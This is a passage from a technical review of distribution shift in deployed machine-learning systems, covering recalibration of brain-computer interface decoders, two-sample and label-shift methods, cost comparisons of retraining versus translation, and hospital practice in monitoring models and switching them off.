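The simulation had a user who moved a cursor towards targets and reacted to its position with a delay of 200 milliseconds. The simulated neurons' encoding of direction changed slightly each day. Its similarity to the previous day's encoding was 0.91, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Its similarity to the first day's encoding fell to about 0.52 after a week and below 0.01 after 60 days.

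The researchers tested two versions of each unlabelled method. The direct version always started from the first day's decoder, while the chained version started from the previous day's result. The table shows the average time to reach a target on day 60, with trials limited to 10 seconds.

| Method | Direct | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | 9.57 s | – |
| Rotation | 8.58 s | about twice as long as retraining with labels |
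| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| Retraining with labels | 1.54 s | – |

Chained PRI-T did about as well as retraining with labels, and the difference of 0.04 seconds could easily be due to chance. Chaining also helped rotation considerably, but the cursor still became uncontrollable in some runs.

### Why errors accumulate in a chain

Chained rotation aligns each day's recordings with the previous day's, back to the first day. The full translation is the product of these rotations, so it includes the error in each one. If each rotation is wrong by about 5°, clockwise or anticlockwise at random, the typical error after n days is 5° × √n, or about 39° after 60 days. More data can make each new rotation more accurate but cannot reveal earlier errors, because the method treats yesterday's alignment as correct. Aligning directly with the first day avoids the accumulation,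 but the recordings eventually have too little in common to align.

If each update instead removed half of the existing error before adding its own 5°, the typical error would level off at about 5.8°. PRI-T can remove old errors because the user sees the cursor and corrects its course. If an outdated decoder always sends the cursor 60° to the left of the user's aim, and the user keeps aiming straight at the target, the cursor follows a curve and travels twice the direct distance before arriving. PRI-T can infer from the path where the user wanted to go and relabel all of it, including the misdirected start, so the new decoder can learn the right direction. This works only while the user can still reach targets, and with an error of 90° the cursor would circle the target without getting any closer.

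Wilson and colleagues tested this by running chained rotation in the simulator until the decoder's error was at least 70°, then switching methods for five days. Further rotation at best kept the error from growing, no matter how much data it had. PRI-T and RTI reduced the error far below its starting level.

The user's corrections also explain why PRI-T failed on widely separated pairs of real sessions. T5 had made those recordings using a different decoder, so they contained no reactions to the old decoder's mistakes. An image classifier that updates itself without labels also lacks this kind of feedback, and it can collapse because the image does not change when the classifier gets it wrong.

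### A month with one participant

The researchers then had T5 use three decoders in turn over 28 days. One was fixed except for its offsets, one used rotation to align each day's data directly with the first day's, and PRI-T retrained the third after each block of trials. The researchers provided no labels after the first day, but T5 had to rest for 30 seconds at the start of each session so they could reset the offsets.

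PRI-T consistently gave the fastest control, and its advantage was largest when T5's brain activity differed most from the first day. Rotation was unreliable and often no better than the fixed decoder, as on day 12. The researchers did not try chained rotation with T5, so the evidence that errors accumulate in chained rotation comes only from the simulator.

The fixed decoder partly recovered on its own, from an average of 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.61 on day 28, apparently because T5's brain activity had drifted back towards its original pattern. Rotation also beat the fixed decoder on day 28. The simulator does not allow for brain activity to drift back, since its drift always continues away from the first day at a steady rate. It may therefore exaggerate how badly a fixed decoder or direct alignment would do over two months.

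### Other people and other tasks

T5's recordings may also be unusually unstable. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) followed two people, whose electrodes were in a different part of the brain from T5's, for 1,106 and 871 days. It found that their main patterns of activity stayed stable after alignment. Wilson and colleagues suggest that human recordings may drift more than those of monkeys, which could help explain why alignment looked better in the earlier studies. Wilson and colleagues also did not test Cycle-GAN, the best method in the 2023 study, so their results are stronger evidence against rotation than against translation in general.

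There is some evidence that direct training works better than alignment when labels are available. In *From monkeys to humans*, Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023) predicted a monkey's muscle activity from the brain activity of another monkey or a paralysed man attempting the same movements. Training a new decoder on the second individual's brain activity consistently gave more accurate predictions than aligning that activity with the first monkey's and reusing the first monkey's decoder.

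PRI-T also depends on a task in which the user's path reveals a target. Everyday computer use is less orderly because people pause, read and scroll. Wilson and colleagues tested PRI-T on three recorded sessions in which a second participant, T11, wrote emails and browsed the web. PRI-T learned from these recordings and usually needed less data than RTI, but it did not fully match training with labels. T11 never used the resulting decoders to control a cursor.

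Speech has no target on a screen, but a user can confirm whether the computer wrote the right sentence. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), known as T15, who used a speech decoder at home for 19 months. The latest version of the system combines translation with retraining. It learns a new offset for the inputs each day and keeps fine-tuning the decoder in the background, using sentences from that day and three earlier days. It adopts an update only if it performs better on held-out sentences. The researchers also periodically retrained the model on older data, including sentences that T15 had confirmed as correct.

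With this version, T15 needed at most 20 prompted sentences a day for calibration, and in formal tests the decoder got 99.2% of words right. Card and colleagues did not test the daily offset and the fine-tuning separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. To control a cursor, T15 still had to calibrate the decoder every day, which took an average of 16.9 minutes with a linear decoder and 9.2 minutes with the neural network that replaced it.

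## Diagnosing the shift and choosing a response

Before choosing among these responses, an operator has to find out what has changed. The operator can compare old and new inputs without labels, but needs labels to tell whether the right answers have also changed.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test measures how unlikely the difference between two batches of data would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as a sensor reading. For every value z, it compares the share of old readings at or below z with the share of new ones, and it keeps the largest difference, D. With n readings in each batch and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm if

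D > 1.36 × √(2/n).

With 50 readings per batch, the limit is 0.27. The fault that adds 1.5 to the sorting machine's readings creates a true difference of 0.36, so 50 readings are usually enough. A drift of 0.3 creates a difference of only 0.07, which takes about 700 readings per batch to detect. The saturated sensor creates a difference of 0.38, so this test detects it easily, although a control chart of averages did not.

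Images and medical records contain many numbers. An operator can test each number separately, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests, or test them all together with a method such as maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar inputs are within each batch with how similar they are between batches. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated shifts in two collections of small images and found that the two approaches worked about equally well. The best method overall was to test the classifier's output probabilities instead of the images. With 20 new images, this method detected large shifts 54% of the time. It needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts at the same rate.

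### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The engineer can also compare the batches by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each batch for training and the other half for testing. If the classifier is right clearly more than 50% of the time, the distributions differ. For the fault that adds 1.5, the best classifier labels every reading above 0.75 as new and is right 68% of the time.

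In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, this method did badly with 100 or fewer new images but caught up when given more. It has the advantage of also showing which inputs look most unlike the old ones. When the researchers applied it to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, many of the images it picked out were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

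The same classifier can help with retraining under covariate shift, when the old labels are still correct. Dive into Deep Learning describes weighting each old example by the classifier's estimated odds that it came from the new data. An example with an 80% chance counts four times as much as one with a 50% chance. This weighting can't add kinds of examples that the old data lacks. If the correct labels have changed, it gives extra weight to labels that are now wrong.

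### Labelling a small sample

The operator can measure accuracy directly by labelling a random sample of new inputs. Fifty labelled parts are enough to detect the fault that adds 1.5, because the expected accuracy of 65.1% is almost four standard errors below the old 84.1%. The drift of 0.3 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, and the operator would need over 5,000 labels for a loss that small to equal two standard errors.

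Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the inputs that the old-versus-new classifier is most sure are new. In their experiments, this gave a good idea of the model's accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample would need. But because these inputs are the most unusual, the model's accuracy may drop more on them than it does on average.

Labels also help identify the type of shift, because they let the operator compare the class frequencies, the inputs within each class, and the right answers for similar inputs. After the fault, the two classes are still equally common, but the readings in both are 1.5 higher. This rules out label shift, but it does not prove that the sensor is at fault, because a new material could have raised all the parts' readings. Measuring reference parts again would show whether the sensor has changed.

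### When a detected shift does no harm

With enough data, a test will detect shifts that don't matter in practice. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects from one side as the old data and photographs from the other side as the new data. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found the same with newer models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, covering hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and census records, accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. Five standard shift detectors still separated the new data from the old, with an AUC of at least 0.9. Inputs can change a great deal without the model getting more cases wrong. A hospital might still object to losing four points, so each operator has to set its own threshold.

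*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that earlier monitors raise false alarms on harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the model's average loss and raises an alarm only when it rises too far above its level before deployment.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

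If only the class frequencies have changed, an operator can correct the model's outputs without any new labels. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from a period when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, it flags 5% of patients. The true rate may be even higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify ambiguous X-rays as negative.

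Their method estimates the true rate using the model's confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each class. For the sorting machine, labelled source data give this matrix:

| | Negative parts | Positive parts |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts negative | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Model predicts positive | 15.9% | 84.1% |

Suppose the machine now calls 70.5% of parts positive. If π is the true share of positive parts, then

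0.705 = 0.841π + 0.159(1 − π),

so π = (0.705 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159) = 0.80. With more than two classes, the same step means solving several such equations together.

The operator then multiplies each prediction's odds of "positive" by four, because the training data had one positive part for every negative one and now there are four. For a reading of −0.5, the model gives a 27% chance that the part is positive, or odds of 0.37. The corrected odds are 1.47, a 60% chance, so the prediction changes from negative to positive. Over all parts, this correction raises accuracy to 88.8%, the same as moving the cut to −0.69 did.

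This correction changes only the model's outputs, so it is distinct from restoring the environment, retraining the model or translating its inputs.

The estimate is less accurate when the model distinguishes the classes poorly, because the formula divides any error in the observed share of positive predictions by the difference between its two rates, here 0.68. With 500 new parts, the estimate of π is typically off by 3 percentage points. For a model that is right only 55% of the time in each class, the typical error would be 22 points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a method that uses the model's probabilities, instead of a confusion matrix, to find the class frequencies that make the new data most likely.

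The correction can do harm if something else has changed. After the fault that adds 1.5, the machine classifies 84.3% of parts as positive, and the formula gives π = 100.2%, an impossible value that would tip off the operator. After the drift of 0.3, half of the parts are still positive, but the formula gives a believable estimate of 61%, and the correction lowers accuracy from 83.1% to 81%. A few labelled parts from each class can show whether the old confusion matrix still holds.

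### Matching the response to the cause

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list causes of shift in hospitals and suggest a remedy for each. They recommend recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it when a new treatment changes patients' risks. When a hospital changes how it stores data, they suggest retraining only the models whose data cannot be converted from the old format. The table combines their advice with the evidence from other fields.

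| What has changed | Typical evidence | First response to consider |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor or data feed is faulty | Reference objects give new readings, or values are missing | Repair it |
| A new device or format carries the same information | Engineers can match old and new inputs | Translate, or retrain if no reliable conversion exists |
| Only the class frequencies | Each class looks as it did before | Correct the outputs |
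| New kinds of input have appeared | Errors are concentrated on unfamiliar inputs | Retrain on labelled examples of them |
| The right answers | Familiar inputs have new labels | Retrain on new labels |
| Nobody knows yet, and errors are dangerous | Accuracy has fallen or users report problems | Switch the model off while investigating |

### What each response costs

When more than one response would work, cost can decide between them.

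| Response | Initial cost | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Finding and repairing the fault | Inspection and upkeep |
| Retraining | Labels, computing, validation and sometimes renewed approval | The same costs again for each new target |
| Translation | Building and validating the translator | Computing and delay for every input |

In a hypothetical example, retraining costs $30,500, while a translator costs $25,000 to build and validate, plus $0.001 per input. Translation is $5,500 cheaper at the start, so the two break even after 5,500/0.001 = 5.5 million inputs.

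Now suppose that translation is one percentage point less accurate than retraining and that each error costs $1. The additional errors cost an average of $0.01 per input, ten times as much as the computing. Translation then costs $0.011 more per input than running the retrained model, and the break-even point falls to 500,000 inputs.

| Inputs | Retraining | Translation, equally accurate | Translation, one point less accurate |
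|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $30,500 | $25,100 | $26,100 |
| 500,000 | $30,500 | $25,500 | $30,500 |
| 5.5 million | $30,500 | $30,500 | $85,500 |

A small difference in accuracy can therefore matter more than the price of computing. If translation were one point more accurate instead, it would be cheaper at any volume.

The resources a response requires also affect whether to respond at all. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared rules for maintaining a model on 13 data streams, scoring each rule by the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When the penalty for retraining equaled that for one wrong prediction, the best rule on every stream was either to retrain at regular intervals or to retrain whenever a shift detector raised an alarm.

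The paper's own, more cautious rule waits for enough labels and a measured loss of accuracy, then tests the new model before adopting it. On four data streams, it beat both simpler rules and doing nothing, but only when the number of wrong predictions treated as equivalent to one retraining fell within a certain range. On a stream of forest data, that range was 146 to 1,706. Above it, doing nothing was better.

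### Combining responses

If labels will take weeks to arrive, an operator can translate the inputs in the meantime and retrain the model later. In another invented example, a model receives 50,000 inputs a week, a shift has lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the translator from the previous example would recover nine of them. At $1 per error, doing nothing costs $5,000 a week.

If labels take eight weeks, doing nothing costs $40,000. Translation costs $29,400, made up of $25,000 for the translator, $400 for computing and $4,000 for the remaining errors. If labels take four weeks, doing nothing costs $20,000 and translation costs $27,200, so the operator should wait.

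Engineers should save and label the original inputs, because a model retrained only on translated inputs would still need the translator. When they install a model retrained on the original inputs, they should remove the translator, because otherwise the system would correct for the shift twice.

Repair and output correction also work well together. If a sensor fails during an epidemic, a hospital can repair it first and then estimate the new rate of disease from its readings. If the hospital estimated the rate first, the faulty readings would distort the estimate.

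### Switching a model off

An operator who has no safe correction ready can stop using the model. Finlayson and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan Hospital did this in April 2020, when it deactivated an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which Finlayson and colleagues say caused spurious alerts. The hospital already had a committee that oversaw its AI systems and could decide to stop using the model.

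Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, and some of the additional alerts could be correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

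Switching a model off also removes its correct answers, so the decision depends on what they are worth. If a correct alert saves $200 and a false one wastes $10 of a nurse's time, the alerts are worth having as long as more than one in 21 is correct. This holds only if the nurses have time to respond to every alert. If the hospital does switch the model off, it needs another way to find the patients, which is harder if its staff have come to rely on the model.

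### How operators respond in practice

Retraining is a standard response in industry, but not the only one. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on such systems, 77% of whom monitor them in use. Respondents' remedies for falling performance included retraining and going back to an earlier version. Their remedies for changes in the data included automatic retraining, adjustments to the data pipeline and quality checks. The paper does not list translating inputs for a frozen model, although some pipeline adjustments may amount to that.

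In the survey, 44% of respondents took one or two days to find and fix a problem, and about 40% took three days or more. These times cover all kinds of problems, including slow responses and overloaded servers. The survey does not show how often people chose each remedy or how well it worked.

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to a US government brief (ASTP, 2025). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of these hospitals monitored it after installation, though fewer did so for all or most of their models (ASTP, 2025).

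Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no well-established monitoring system. One expert described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Another said that when predictions drift past a set limit, the team first tries retraining the model and changing its thresholds, and may then redesign its features.

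*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a problem first and treating retraining as one of several options. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that the evidence for automated retraining in healthcare comes largely from past, simulated or synthetic data rather than live use. In workshops described in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor AI systems.

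### Checks after any response

Whichever response the operator chooses, they should test the whole system on a random sample of newly labelled inputs from the target. None of these inputs should have been used to train the model, build the translator or choose the correction. About 570 labels are enough to measure an accuracy of around 84% to within 3 percentage points.

The operator should also test on old cases if the old conditions might return or still occur at some sites. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that whenever developers refine a model, they repeat every test done before its first use.

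An overall score can hide a failure in a rare group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, and a random sample of 500 patients will contain about ten from that group. The operator therefore has to collect more labels for rare groups and report their results separately.

Finally, the operator needs to keep the old model, translator and settings, and decide in advance what result would trigger a return to them. In Sadeghian and colleagues' rule, a new model handles a fifth of the inputs during a trial period and then all of them, and the system goes back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse. However, when retraining took few resources, removing the trial period improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, partly because good new models took over all the inputs sooner.

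The rule also blocks retraining while the inputs look corrupted. Its filter caught 99.9% of blatantly corrupted inputs but only 0.5% of subtly corrupted ones. On the stream with subtle corruption, the system went back to old models but still scored worse than rules that simply retrained. Going back helps only if the old model is still the better one. If the right answers have changed, both versions may be too inaccurate to use, and the operator may have to switch the model off until a better one is ready.
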